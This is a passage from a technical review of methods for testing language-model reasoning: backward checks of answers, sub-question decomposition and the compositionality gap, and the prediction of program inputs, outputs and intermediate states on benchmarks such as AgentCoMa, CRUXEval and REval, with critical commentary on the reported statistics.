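LEDOM can give a solution a low score when the solution makes part of the question look unlikely. In one case, it gave a low score to the ordinary model's preferred solution, which ignored the fact that a download had to restart. This makes it more like RCoT than FOBAR. A solution that copied out the question before making an arithmetic mistake would presumably score well. LEDOM doesn't solve a backward problem to produce this score, and it would be bad at solving one. Before additional training on mathematics, its larger version solved only 1.7% of GSM8K problems.

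| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Most likely answer | 81.8 | 42.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| | Chosen with LEDOM | 84.1 | 43.6 | 13.3 | 27.5 |
| QwenMath-7B | Most likely answer | 95.6 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 55.0 |
| | Chosen with LEDOM | 96.1 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 57.5 |

The AIME contest has only 30 problems, so QwenMath's gain of 6.6 points is two more correct answers. Yin and colleagues also compare their method only with the model's most likely answer and with a random choice from the 64 solutions. They could easily have included a vote over the same 64 solutions, which might have done as well as their method or better, given how well voting did against the earlier checks.

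### Models that reason at length

Newer models can try several approaches and check their own work before they answer, so a separate backward check might add little. But they are usually tested on harder problems, which leave them more room for improvement than GSM8K left GPT-4.

*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that masked numbers still help. The researchers tested small models that reason at length, including Qwen3-4B and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, on problems from AIME and other contests. When they used recovery of a hidden number to choose among a model's answers, accuracy rose by 9.3 points without further training. This method also requires several answers to choose from, so a vote among them might have produced some of the gain.

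She and colleagues also used the check for training. A model solves a problem, then tries to recover a hidden number from its own answer, and gets a reward if it succeeds. This training requires no answer key, and it raised average accuracy on four contests by 6.4 points. They hide only part of the problem because the whole question can't be recovered from the answer alone. For example, 8 is the total when a box holds 3 red balls and 5 blue ones, but it is also the answer to 10 − 2.

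The gain in accuracy suggests that the reward was right often enough to be useful. But a model would also get the reward for answering 121 and then recovering Leila's $100, so training could reinforce a consistent misreading. She and colleagues choose hidden numbers with a unique value, which prevents unfair failures but doesn't prevent this problem.

In *BiVerify* (November 2026), Zou, Zhao and colleagues use a broader backward check, in which a model checks whether its answer satisfies the conditions in the problem, using software for algebra and exact arithmetic. They point out that an answer can satisfy every condition and still be incomplete. If a problem asks for all numbers whose square is 9, for example, the answer 3 passes a backward check even though −3 is missing. BiVerify therefore also checks the written solution step by step and accepts an answer only if it passes both checks.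 If the answer fails either check, the model revises the answer or the check and tries again.

BiVerify was tested on 170 contest problems with seven model settings, including GPT-5.4-Mini and two DeepSeek models, some with extended reasoning turned on. Its average accuracy was 13.5 points higher than that of the best competing method, and the two directions together did better than either alone. It's hard to say how much of that gain comes from working backward, because BiVerify also has the software and several chances to revise. The only voting method in the comparison used just three attempts per problem.

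The software should prevent most arithmetic slips, but it depends on the model to describe the problem correctly. If the model incorrectly describes Ali as receiving all of Leila's $100, the software will confirm that he has $121.

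## Sub-questions compared with the full problem

A sub-question, such as how much Leila gave Ali, checks an intermediate step of a solution, while a backward check starts from the final answer. CogMath's step questions often include the value of the step, but with a sub-question the model has to work out that value. A model can correctly answer both the full problem and a sub-question, only one of them, or neither.

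### Four outcomes

*SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) sets out these four outcomes for models that answer questions about pictures. One of its main questions is "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", and the sub-question asks whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow. A model that answers "yes" and then "green" probably didn't use the color to judge ripeness.

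Crowd workers wrote roughly three sub-questions for each main question. The table shows how often each outcome occurred for Pythia, a leading model of 2018, counting each main question once for every sub-question it has.

| Main question | Sub-question | Share of pairs | What it suggests | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50.1% | Sound reasoning | The two answers are unrelated |
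| Right | Wrong | 19.7% | A shortcut or a lucky guess | The model used other evidence, such as black spots on the peel |
| Wrong | Right | 17.4% | A failure to put the parts together | The model lacked some other fact |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12.8% | A mistake in the part spoiled the whole | The model made two separate mistakes |

Another explanation for the second row is that the solver took a different valid route, like the one that reaches Ali's total without working out what Leila gave. That would explain why a wrong answer to the sub-question did no harm, but not why a solver who can halve a larger number on that route couldn't halve Leila's $100. The solver may have misunderstood the sub-question. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a model might detect that the bananas are yellow but fail to connect this with the word "yellow".

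When Pythia got the main question right, it got the sub-question wrong 28.3% of the time. The researchers warn that such models may learn common answers instead of reasoning from the picture. The other results strengthen this worry. Pythia got 74% of main questions right when it got the sub-question right, and 61% when it got the sub-question wrong. It got both right on 50% of the pairs, compared with the 47% expected if the two answers had been unrelated. Two right answers from Pythia were therefore hardly any evidence that one depended on the other. Guessing must have helped, since many of the questions have yes-or-no answers. Crowd workers who saw neither the picture nor the sub-questions got 52% of the main questions right.

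The third row is also ambiguous, although the researchers call it a definite reasoning failure. They base this on crowd workers who saw only the sub-questions and their answers and got 89.3% of the main questions right. But those workers saw all the sub-questions for a picture, while each pair in the table includes only one. A model that knows one of three necessary facts can get the main question wrong without reasoning badly. The researchers also didn't check that each sub-question was necessary, because workers would have had to think of every possible way to answer the main question.

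Training on the sub-questions made Pythia appear more consistent. When it got the main question right, it also got the sub-question right 76.2% of the time, up from 71.7%. A method that also trained it to attend to the same part of the image for both questions raised this to 76.8%. But its accuracy on the main questions barely changed. On a balanced set of sub-questions, where favoring common answers doesn't help, its consistency was 75.7% before training and 74.6% or 75.8% afterward, depending on the method. The training may therefore have taught it which answers to sub-questions are common, rather than how to use those answers.

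### Parts right, whole wrong

In 2022, Press and colleagues used the term "compositionality gap" for cases where a model can answer the parts of a question but not the whole. They tested GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts that required recalling two facts in turn, such as "When did the person who gave the 'I have a dream' speech die?" The models often failed these questions even when they could answer both parts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms the finding with newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on a wider range of tasks, such as adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result.

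The name now covers more than one measure. Let *P* be the set of problems on which the model gets both parts right, and *W* the set on which it gets the whole right. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* defines the gap as the share of all problems that are in *P* but not in *W*. Other researchers subtract one overall score from the other, which gives

share(*P*) − share(*W*) = share(*P* but not *W*) − share(*W* but not *P*)

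Suppose a model gets both parts right on 80 of 100 problems and solves 51 full problems, including 6 where it missed a part. It therefore failed the full problem on 35 of the 80. The gap is 35% by the first definition and 29% by the second, because the second subtracts the 6 problems the model solved despite missing a part. A gap of zero by the second definition could mean that results on the parts and the full problem always agree, or that the two kinds of disagreement are equally common.

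#### Everyday knowledge plus one calculation

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the second definition. Its benchmark, one of the six that ReverseMath reversed, has 180 test problems written by people. Each requires a choice that depends on everyday knowledge and then a single calculation. In one sample problem, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. All the electrical items have to go into a weatherproof cabinet, and the question is how many there are. The answer is 5.

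The first sub-question leaves out the numbers and asks which items go into the cabinet. The second names the drill, the cords and the leaf blower and asks how many items there are. This supplies the answer to the first, so the model only has to add.

Across 61 models from 2025 or earlier, the median accuracy was above 85% on each step but 42% on the full problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models and for people.

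| Solver | First step | Second step | Both steps | Full problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.3 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 94.4 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| People | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

The average gap was 29 points for the 16 models that Alazraki and colleagues studied most closely. Models that had learned to reason at length did no better than the others. Prompting the models to ask and answer their own follow-up questions only reduced the gap to 27 points. In a preliminary test of closed models from OpenAI and Google, scores on the full problem ranged from 28% to 72%.

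People had no gap, getting 82.8% of the full problems right and both parts right for 78.9%, but this comparison slightly favors them. Different people answered the full problem and each of its parts, so the 78.9% combines two people's answers. One person answering both parts would probably have got both right more often, raising that figure closer to 82.8% or even above it.

Some of the gap may come from distraction, because the full problem contains more text than the first sub-question. When the researchers added the unused numbers to the first sub-question, average accuracy fell from about 88% to 81%, which could explain up to a quarter of the gap. Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost only 2.

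A model can also get an everyday-knowledge step wrong in the full problem after getting it right as a sub-question. In one problem, a fitness app awards a medal for each sports event with at least 20 active athletes. When asked only which events qualify, Llama 3.3 70B correctly excluded basketball, because two teams of five make only 10 players. In the full problem, the user had played basketball four times. The model then counted basketball as qualifying, on the grounds that two teams of five and "multiple matches per session" would make at least 20 athletes, and it awarded four medals too many.

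Alazraki and colleagues suspect that models treat problems mixing everyday knowledge with arithmetic as pure arithmetic because such problems are rare in training data. They examined which neurons contributed to the correct answer in two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons for the full problem overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic step and by only 3% with those for the everyday-knowledge step. But the full problem and the arithmetic step have nearly the same text and the same answer (5 in the garage problem), whereas the answer to the everyday-knowledge step is a list of objects. The overlap would probably be similar even if the model had used both kinds of knowledge.

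#### Gaps close to zero

The gap almost disappeared on two older benchmarks whose steps are of the same type. On MultiArith, the 16 models solved nearly every step and nearly every full problem, so there was little room for a gap. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step general knowledge questions, they got both parts right 53% of the time and the full question right 52% of the time.

These averages don't mean that the answers to each full Bamboogle question and its parts always agreed. More than 80% of the failures on full questions involved at least one wrong part, so up to 20% of the failures, or as many as 10% of all questions, may have had every part right. In that case, for the gap to be only one point, about as many questions must have had a right answer to the whole and a wrong answer to a part.

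### Ten steps in a university problem

AgentCoMa's problems have only two steps. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested sub-questions on problems with much longer solutions. Its 449 problems come from university courses, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 59.7%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 55.5%.

They divided each instructor's solution into sub-questions with answers a grader could check. They had a language model propose the divisions and people review them. They then studied the problems Gemini 3 Flash had failed, which included 126 without pictures. Solutions to those 126 average about 11 steps.

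The first experiment tested one step at a time. Gemini 3 Flash received the original problem, all the earlier sub-questions with their correct answers, and the next sub-question. It answered each sub-question eight times and was right about 80 to 90% of the time at most points in the solution. According to the paper, an inability to carry out individual steps was not the main reason for the failures.

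That doesn't follow from the average. If a model has an 85% chance of getting each of 11 steps right, independently of the others, it will get all of them right only 17% of the time. And if every failed problem contained one or two steps that the model could never do, its accuracy on the steps would be 91% or 82%, which is what the experiment found. To rule this out, Gao and colleagues would have to report the lowest step score within each problem, but they average over problems instead.

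The sub-questions also make the solution easier to find. Each one specifies the next step, and the earlier answers keep the model from building on its own mistakes. In the full problem, the model has to choose the steps itself, and any mistake it makes can carry into later steps.

#### Supplying the questions or the answers

The second experiment separated these two kinds of help. Gemini 3 Flash tried the full problem again with one of four additions:

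- the sub-questions up to a certain step, with their answers
- the same sub-questions without answers
- one sub-question with its answer
- one sub-question without its answer

Sub-questions helped clearly more when they came with their answers, especially in the middle of the solution. A single sub-question with its answer helped nearly as much as a long series of sub-questions without answers, but a single sub-question without its answer left accuracy low. The paper shows the size of these effects only in graphs.

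Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's main difficulty is deriving correct intermediate results and using them in later steps, not working out which questions to ask. The experiment supports this fairly well, but it also fits the possibility that each failed problem contains one or two steps the model can't do. If the model goes wrong at step 4, the correct result of step 6 lets it continue from there, while a list of questions doesn't get it past step 4. Some answers near the end may reveal most of the final answer, but that can't explain why the advantage was largest in the middle.

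They also suggest that models make more mistakes because their solutions are longer than the instructors', by about 1.5 steps for problems without pictures. But Gemini 3 Flash's solutions were also about 1.3 steps longer on the problems it got right, so extra length is a poor way to tell success from failure.

### Whole right, part wrong

Gao and colleagues studied only failed problems, so their experiments can't show how often a model answers the full problem correctly but gets a sub-question wrong. For questions that require two facts, *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020) proposed the model failure rate, which is the share of correctly answered full questions for which the model fails a sub-question. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the relative pass rate for those sub-questions.

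Systems of that period often answered the full question correctly after failing one of its sub-questions. *Prompt-based Conservation Learning for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022) tested several on 1,000 questions and found that they had a better than 20% chance of answering the full question when they got only one of its two sub-questions right. *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (2022) reports chances of 4 to 46% or 15 to 75%, depending on which sub-question the model had failed. Success on the full question was most closely related to success on the last sub-question, partly because the two have the same answer. For example, if the full question asks where a film's director was born, the last sub-question asks where that person was born, and the same city answers both.

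AgentCoMa's published averages allow a rough estimate of how often newer models solve a full problem but fail at least one of its parts. The six smallest of the 16 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, solved about 33% of the full problems. This mismatch occurred on about 6% of all problems, or nearly a fifth of those they solved. The ten larger models solved about 62%, and the mismatch occurred on about 5% of all problems, or less than a tenth of those they solved. A correct answer from a larger model was therefore better evidence that it could also solve the parts.

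#### Turning steps into separate questions

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) provides another estimate, in a study of whether models can use new facts that conflict with what they have learned. To find out which facts each model lacked, the researchers first turned the steps of worked solutions into separate "probing questions". They did this for 500 mathematics problems, as well as for coding problems and questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database.

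In one example, three pencils and an eraser cost $1.24, five pencils and an eraser cost $1.82, and the problem asks for the price of a pencil. The solution subtracts one equation from the other to get 2*p* = 0.58, so a pencil costs 29 cents. A language model turned this into a series of questions:

- The first repeats the prices and asks which two equations they give.
- The next supplies the equations 3*p* + *e* = 1.24 and 5*p* + *e* = 1.82 and asks which operation will eliminate *e*.
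- Another starts from the subtraction and leads to the value of *p*.

Each question has to make sense without the original problem, so later ones must include earlier results. As in *Classroom Final Exam*, a model can therefore answer every question correctly without being able to find the solution. The second question here even reveals that the aim is to eliminate *e*.

Each model answered each question ten times, and Feng and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model's most common answer was correct. The marking was sometimes generous. One question asks how to combine −3*i* and 12*i*, and the expected answer is 9*i*. The instructions to the model that marked the replies include an example in which "add or subtract their coefficients" is accepted, although it describes a method and doesn't give the result.

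#### Correct answers with missing steps

The researchers then gave models the full problems and checked whether the written reasoning stated or implied every required fact. GPT-4.1-mini, a model from April 2025, answered 94.0% of the mathematics problems correctly. For 79.3% of the problems, it answered correctly and its reasoning included every required fact. So about 16% of its correct answers came with reasoning that lacked at least one required fact.

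Lack of knowledge explains little of this. When the researchers supplied the facts that GPT-4.1-mini had got wrong, its accuracy rose to 98.7%, but about 12% of its correct answers still lacked a fact. It may have left out obvious steps or solved the problem another way. The problems specified which procedures to use, which should have limited alternative solutions. But two models that checked the data rated only 88% of the facts as necessary, on average across the three subjects. With about five facts per mathematics problem, nearly half the problems would contain at least one unnecessary fact if such facts were spread randomly.

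The result also depends on how much a model writes down. With the missing facts supplied, Qwen3-1.7B solved 57.6% of the mathematics problems in its ordinary mode and 75.6% when it could think for longer. But the share of problems it solved while including every fact in its solution fell from 49.2% to 7.1%. The model probably did most of the work in its extended thinking and then wrote a shorter solution, since it is unlikely to have understood the steps less well while solving more problems. A missing step is therefore much weaker evidence of bad reasoning than a wrong step.

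The questions about Wikidata facts are better for finding answers that are right by luck. Without extra facts, GPT-4.1-mini answered 49.8% correctly but included the whole chain of correct facts in only 22.9%, so more than half of its correct answers lacked part of the chain. Feng and colleagues suggest that models sometimes name the wrong person but still get the right answer because both people share the property in question. For example, a model that names a former British prime minister as the current one can still give the correct citizenship.

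Smaller models gained little when Feng and colleagues supplied them with facts for mathematics problems. Llama 3.2 3B scored 52.9% without the facts and 52.7% with them, and Qwen3-4B scored 74.1% and 74.2%. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, made good use of intermediate answers. This may be because it is a stronger model, but the help also differed. Feng and colleagues supplied only facts that a model had got wrong in the probing questions, and a model may fail a problem for other reasons.

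### Putting the model's own answer into the problem

Both studies supplied correct intermediate answers. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, instead supplied the model's own answers to test what they call compositional consistency. If a model says that Leila gave Ali $50, it should give the same total whether the problem says "half of her $100" or "$50".

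They tested it on 400 arithmetic expressions with numbers up to 999 and up to five levels of brackets. For an expression such as (2 × 3) + (6/2), the model first works out 2 × 3. If it answers 6, the researchers put that into the expression and ask for 6 + (6/2). They count the model as consistent if it answered the part correctly and its final answers to the original and simplified expressions match, even if those final answers are wrong.

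No model was consistent more than half the time on these expressions, although GPT-4 did much better than the GPT-3 models. In 90% of the inconsistent cases, the model got the part right but gave two different final answers. This is similar to the compositionality gap, since replacing a part with its value makes the expression shorter. A model can easily get the short version right and the long one wrong, particularly if it has to do large multiplications and divisions without writing out the steps.

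The remaining inconsistent cases involve a wrong answer to the sub-question. Suppose a model says that Leila gave Ali $40, and then gives the total as $71 both for the original problem and for the version in which Leila gives $40. Chen and colleagues count this as inconsistent, because the wrong number didn't change the total. If the second total is $61, they count the case as neither consistent nor inconsistent, since the model has at least used its own answer.

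They also had models turn questions about US geography into database queries. A model was consistent if its query for a phrase was correct and appeared inside its query for the whole question. The highest consistency rate was below 65%. About 59% of the inconsistencies occurred because the query for the phrase was missing from the longer one. In one example, the model wrote stateid('texas') for "Texas" alone but state(name("texas")) inside a longer query. These could be two ways of writing the same thing, so some of these cases may be harmless.

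#### Predicting its own words

The other property they tested is hypothetical consistency, which is whether a model can predict its own output in another context. They tested it because a model asked for the running time of the best film of 2022 first needs its own answer to which film was best.

Each model first continued a passage from Wikipedia or an everyday conversation. The researchers later showed it the same passage with five possible continuations, up to six words long, and asked which one it would write. One was its own, three came from the other models, and one was the original text, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. The three smaller GPT-3 models did no better than chance. The largest, davinci-003, chose its own continuation 26 to 31% of the time for Wikipedia and 30 to 37% of the time for conversations.

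GPT-4 reached 59.9% on six-word continuations of conversations, but only 18 to 27% on Wikipedia. Even the better score is hard to interpret, because the other options came from three much weaker models and the original text. GPT-4 could have picked whichever continuation seemed best without predicting anything about itself. The test is also only loosely connected to solving problems. To find how much money Ali has, a solver needs to know that Leila gave him $50, but it doesn't need to predict how it would word that fact.

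Later models that write out their reasoning no longer have much trouble combining the parts of simple arithmetic problems. The 16 models Alazraki and colleagues tested got both steps of a MultiArith problem right about 98% of the time and the full problem right almost as often. These problems are far easier than Chen and colleagues' expressions because they use much smaller numbers and have only two steps. The same models still failed about half of the full problems on AgentCoMa, where the arithmetic is just as simple but the model must first decide which numbers to use.

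## Predicting inputs and intermediate states of a program

A computer program lists its steps, and running it shows the value of every variable after every line, so testers can ask about any point in the run and check the reply exactly. For a word problem, which doesn't list its steps, testers have to take them from a reference solution or have a model write them.

Both kinds of question can be asked about code. In a forward question, the model is given a program and an input and must predict the output. In a backward question, it is given the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output. In an intermediate-step question, it must predict what happens partway through the run.

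### CRUXEval

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, asked forward and backward questions about 800 short Python functions. They had a language model write about 102,000 functions, kept those that a good programmer could work out in a minute or so, and picked 800 at random. One of their examples, with its variables renamed, has three lines after its heading:

```
def f(text):
    text = text.rstrip("a")
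    text = text.rstrip("e")
    return text
```

The first of these lines removes any a's from the end of the text. The second removes any e's from the end of what remains, and the third returns the result.

The forward question is what the function outputs when the input is "xxxxaaee". This text ends in e, so the first line removes nothing. The second line removes both e's and leaves "xxxxaa". The a's are now at the end, but the first line doesn't run again, so they stay.

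The backward question is to find an input that gives "xxxxaa". That text itself won't work, because the first line would remove its a's. They need at least one e after them, so "xxxxaae" works. So does "xxxxaaeaaa", because the first line removes only the last three a's. There are infinitely many correct answers.

Gu and colleagues run the function on the model's suggested input and accept it if it produces the given output. A question can therefore have several valid answers, which would be a fault in a masked-number test. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), which trains models to step through programs in both directions, reports both this score and the stricter rate of exact matches with the original input. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) instead uses transformations that can be undone in only one way, and asks the model to apply one and then recover the original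 input.

GPT-4 got the forward question about "xxxxaaee" wrong. It answered "xxxx", which is what the function would return if it removed the e's first. GPT-4 got the backward question right with "xxxxaae". That answer would be wrong if the function removed the e's first, so GPT-4 can't have made the same mistake on both questions.

With another function, GPT-4 did seem to make the same mistake in both directions. The function takes two texts, "prefix" and "s", and removes "s" from the start of "prefix". GPT-4 instead removed "prefix" from the start of "s". Given the output "hymi", it suggested the inputs "p" and "phymi", which would be correct if the function worked that way. Gu and colleagues suspect that the name "prefix" misled it. Running the function exposes the mistake, which GPT-4 might have missed if it had checked its own answer by working backward.

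#### Which direction was harder

When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 63% of the outputs and 67% of the inputs right. With written reasoning, it got 82% of the outputs and 75% of the inputs right. So which direction was harder depended on whether it wrote out its steps. Writing them out helps more with the forward question, where the solver only has to follow the program line by line, than with the backward question, where the solver first has to find an input to try.

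Even with written reasoning, GPT-4 failed all ten attempts at 54 of the forward questions and 65 of the backward ones. For 22 functions, it failed every attempt at both questions. If failures in the two directions had been unrelated, there would have been only about four such functions. But for the other 32 functions whose output it never predicted correctly, it found a valid input at least once.

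These scores are now out of date. In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report 91.1% on CRUXEval for a model with only 7 billion parameters, compared with 85.6% for GPT-4o. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) argues that simple functions like CRUXEval's make models look better than they are, and tests models on the same two questions with code from real projects.

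### REval and incremental consistency

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, introduced REval, which adds questions about the middle of a run. The model receives a program, an input and a chosen line, and answers four questions:

1. Does this line run?
2. What are the value and type of a certain variable after it runs?
3. Which line runs next?
4. What is the program's output?

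The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the 15 models and the average for all 15. The last column is the incremental consistency score.

| Model | Line runs | Variable | Next line | Output | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 88.4 | 71.4 | 57.7 | 82.6 | 42.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.8 | 51.6 | 48.6 | 60.7 | 20.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 61.5 | 47.5 | 29.2 | 65.9 | 11.8 |
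| Average | 61.0 | 35.6 | 19.4 | 61.8 | 10.3 |

Chen and colleagues assume that each question requires the knowledge needed for the one before it. A consistent model should therefore be right up to some point in the list and wrong from then on. Each set of four answers gets a score:

| Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 1 |
| Only the first three | 1/2 |
| Only the first two | 1/4 |
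| Only the first | 1/8 |
| Any other combination | 0 |

The incremental consistency score is the average of these scores multiplied by 100. A model scores 0 if it misses the first question, even if it gets the other three right, and 1/8 if it gets only the first right.

The low scores mostly reflect how many answers the models got wrong, although Chen and colleagues interpret them as a sign that most models behave inconsistently. If GPT-4-Turbo's four answers had been unrelated, its accuracy on each question would still have given it a score of about 35. The same calculation gives about 15 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10 for CodeLlama-34B. The actual scores are only 2 to 8 points higher.

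The assumed order of the questions is also doubtful. One program finds the largest prime factor of a number by looping through possible factors and updating a variable called "largest" whenever it finds a bigger prime factor. The question is which line runs after this update when the input is 15. GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeLlama-34B chose the line that returns the result, but the correct answer is the line at the top of the loop.

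Chen and colleagues explain that the factor must be 3 or 5 at this point, so the loop has to continue. But Python goes back to the top of the loop after every pass, including the last, to check whether anything is left, so a model can get this question right without knowing the value of any variable. It can also get the output right without following the loop, because the function is named "largest_prime_factor" and 15 is 3 × 5. If it then got the value of "largest" wrong partway through, REval would score it as inconsistent, although its other answers didn't depend on that value.

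#### Training on intermediate values

Wang and colleagues' small model scored 82.9% on REval, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o. To train it, they added print statements to programs and had the model predict each printed value before the final answer. They used a Python interpreter to get the correct values and rewarded the model for each one it predicted correctly.

Wang and colleagues' model beat an earlier model of the same size, from *CodeReasoner* (2025), by 5.1 points on CRUXEval and 10.6 points on REval. The earlier model learned mainly from rewards for final answers. The larger gain on REval makes sense, since Wang and colleagues trained their model on questions about values during a run, and REval includes such questions.

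Wang and colleagues' reward formula gives a correct final answer its own reward even if the earlier values were wrong. It therefore doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, although they say their method effectively prevents a model from reaching the correct answer through flawed reasoning. To keep the text short, they also put no print statements inside loops, so the model can be rewarded for the value after a loop without having followed each pass.

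### Correct outputs with wrong intermediate values

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much larger gap between models' performance on outputs and on intermediate values. It used 60 programming problems, with about four different programs for each. A model passed a problem only if it predicted every output of every program correctly. Models also wrote 243 questions about steps in the programs, and human experts checked the questions.

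The table shows the percentage of problems passed and the average percentage of step questions answered correctly:

| Model | Outputs, direct | Steps, direct | Outputs, written reasoning | Steps, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 64.9 |
| o3 | 83.5 | 9.7 | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| Claude-4.5 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| Claude-3.7 | 12.1 | 61.9 | 56.0 | 63.0 |

Gao and colleagues call GPT-5's direct results "superficial execution", meaning that it gets the output right without working out the steps correctly. That would be surprising given the other models' results. Claude-3.7 was far worse than GPT-5 at predicting outputs, yet answered three times as many step questions correctly. GPT-5 and o3 may instead have misunderstood the direct prompt. In the direct prompt they print, Gao and colleagues ask for the function's output. If they worded the step questions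 similarly, some models might have given the final output rather than the intermediate result. Counting how often the wrong answers matched the final output would test this.

With written reasoning, each of the four models answered about two thirds of the step questions correctly. Some of the errors may come from unclear questions. One of the examples given to the question writers describes a row of numbers, 10, −1 and 5, and asks for the total when the program stops at −1. The expected answer is 16, because the total was already 6 from an earlier row. Someone who thought the question was about this row alone would answer 10.

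### Both directions on the same program

*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) uses a forward and a backward question about each of 445 programs. In the forward question, the model is given an input and must list every line that runs. In the backward question, the model must change that input so that the program reaches a specified part it didn't reach before. Any input that reaches that part is a correct answer.

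The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model and the best of the 13 models tested. The last column, which is not from the paper, is the product of the forward and backward scores. This is how often both answers would be right if success on one were independent of success on the other.

| Source of programs | Forward (%) | Backward (%) | Both (%) | Both, if unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
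| CRUXEval | 91.9 | 94.3 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
| HumanEval | 83.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| PythonSaga | 59.6 | 91.5 | 55.3 | 54.5 |

The last two columns are almost the same. A correct forward answer from Claude Sonnet 4 was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would also get the backward question right. The same is true of GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4 Reasoning, whose results are all within two points of the prediction. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a partial exception. It got both answers right on 41.0% of the HumanEval programs, compared with a predicted 34.5%.

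Hasanov and colleagues argue that the joint score reliably measures whether a model understands what causes a program to run as it does. But for the three best models, it gives almost no information beyond the two separate scores. GPT-4's failures on CRUXEval's forward and backward questions overlapped much more, perhaps because both questions were about the same run. In Hasanov and colleagues' test, the backward question is about a part of the program that the original run never reached.

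The backward questions were much easier on PythonSaga, which has the most complicated programs. A forward answer has to include exactly the right lines, while a backward answer only has to reach one part of the program. For GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4 Reasoning, the backward task also became easier when the researchers left out the original input and asked for a new one. The original may have distracted the models, since they were always free to ignore it.

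### Programs that run from right to left

A program can also run in a different order from the one in which it is written. In *The Curse of Verbalization*, published in the Findings of EACL 2026, Zhou, Zou and colleagues tested GPT-4o on such programs using Befunge, an obscure programming language in which arrows control the direction the code is read. For each of several reading patterns, they wrote 200 one-line programs that print at most five characters, and asked the model what each would print.

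For example, `>"foo",,,@` runs from left to right. It puts the letters f, o and o on a stack, and each comma removes and prints the top letter, so the output is "oof". The program `<@,,"bar"` runs left, wraps around to the right end, stores r, a and b, and prints "ba".

GPT-4o did best when the program ran only from left to right. It did next best when execution went right and then turned back. Accuracy fell sharply when execution started from the right end or went through the program several times.

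These are still forward questions, because they ask for the output. The results suggest that models have trouble using information in a different order from how they read it. However, a program that starts from the right end also depends on the rule that execution runs off one edge and comes back in at the other. GPT-4o may not have known or applied that rule. Programs that turn around partway don't need it, which could explain why they were easier.

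Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in mathematics problems. They had GPT-4o rewrite each problem so that its facts appeared in the order in which the reference solution uses them, and this generally improved the scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Putting the facts in the opposite order usually lowered scores, but by less than the first order raised them. It sometimes raised scores slightly, so the rewriting itself may have helped a little. The order made little difference to the share of problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved in most of its attempts.

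Backward word problems could be hard partly because of the order in which they give information. Deb and colleagues put the original answer last, but a solver who undoes the steps has to start from it.

### A shortcut through 1,002 steps

The newest results come from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), published in October. It uses 400 cases, mostly from programming contests, and doesn't let the models run code. For each case, it asks for the output for a short run, the output for a longer run, and the values of several variables during and after a loop in the longer run. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, counting missing replies as wrong:

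| Model | Short run | Long run | During loop | After loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |

Longer runs were clearly harder. Across the four model settings with high reasoning, switching to the longer input turned 339 correct answers on Python programs into wrong ones and only 26 wrong answers into correct ones. Random variation between attempts should produce roughly equal numbers of each, so chance can't explain this difference. But the longer inputs often also involve larger numbers and different parts of the program, so length may not be the only cause.

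The lower scores for variables don't necessarily mean that models are worse at intermediate values than at outputs. One program prints a total after its loop, and the question about its variables at that point asks for the total and two others. The model has to get all three right, so this question can't be easier than the one about the output.

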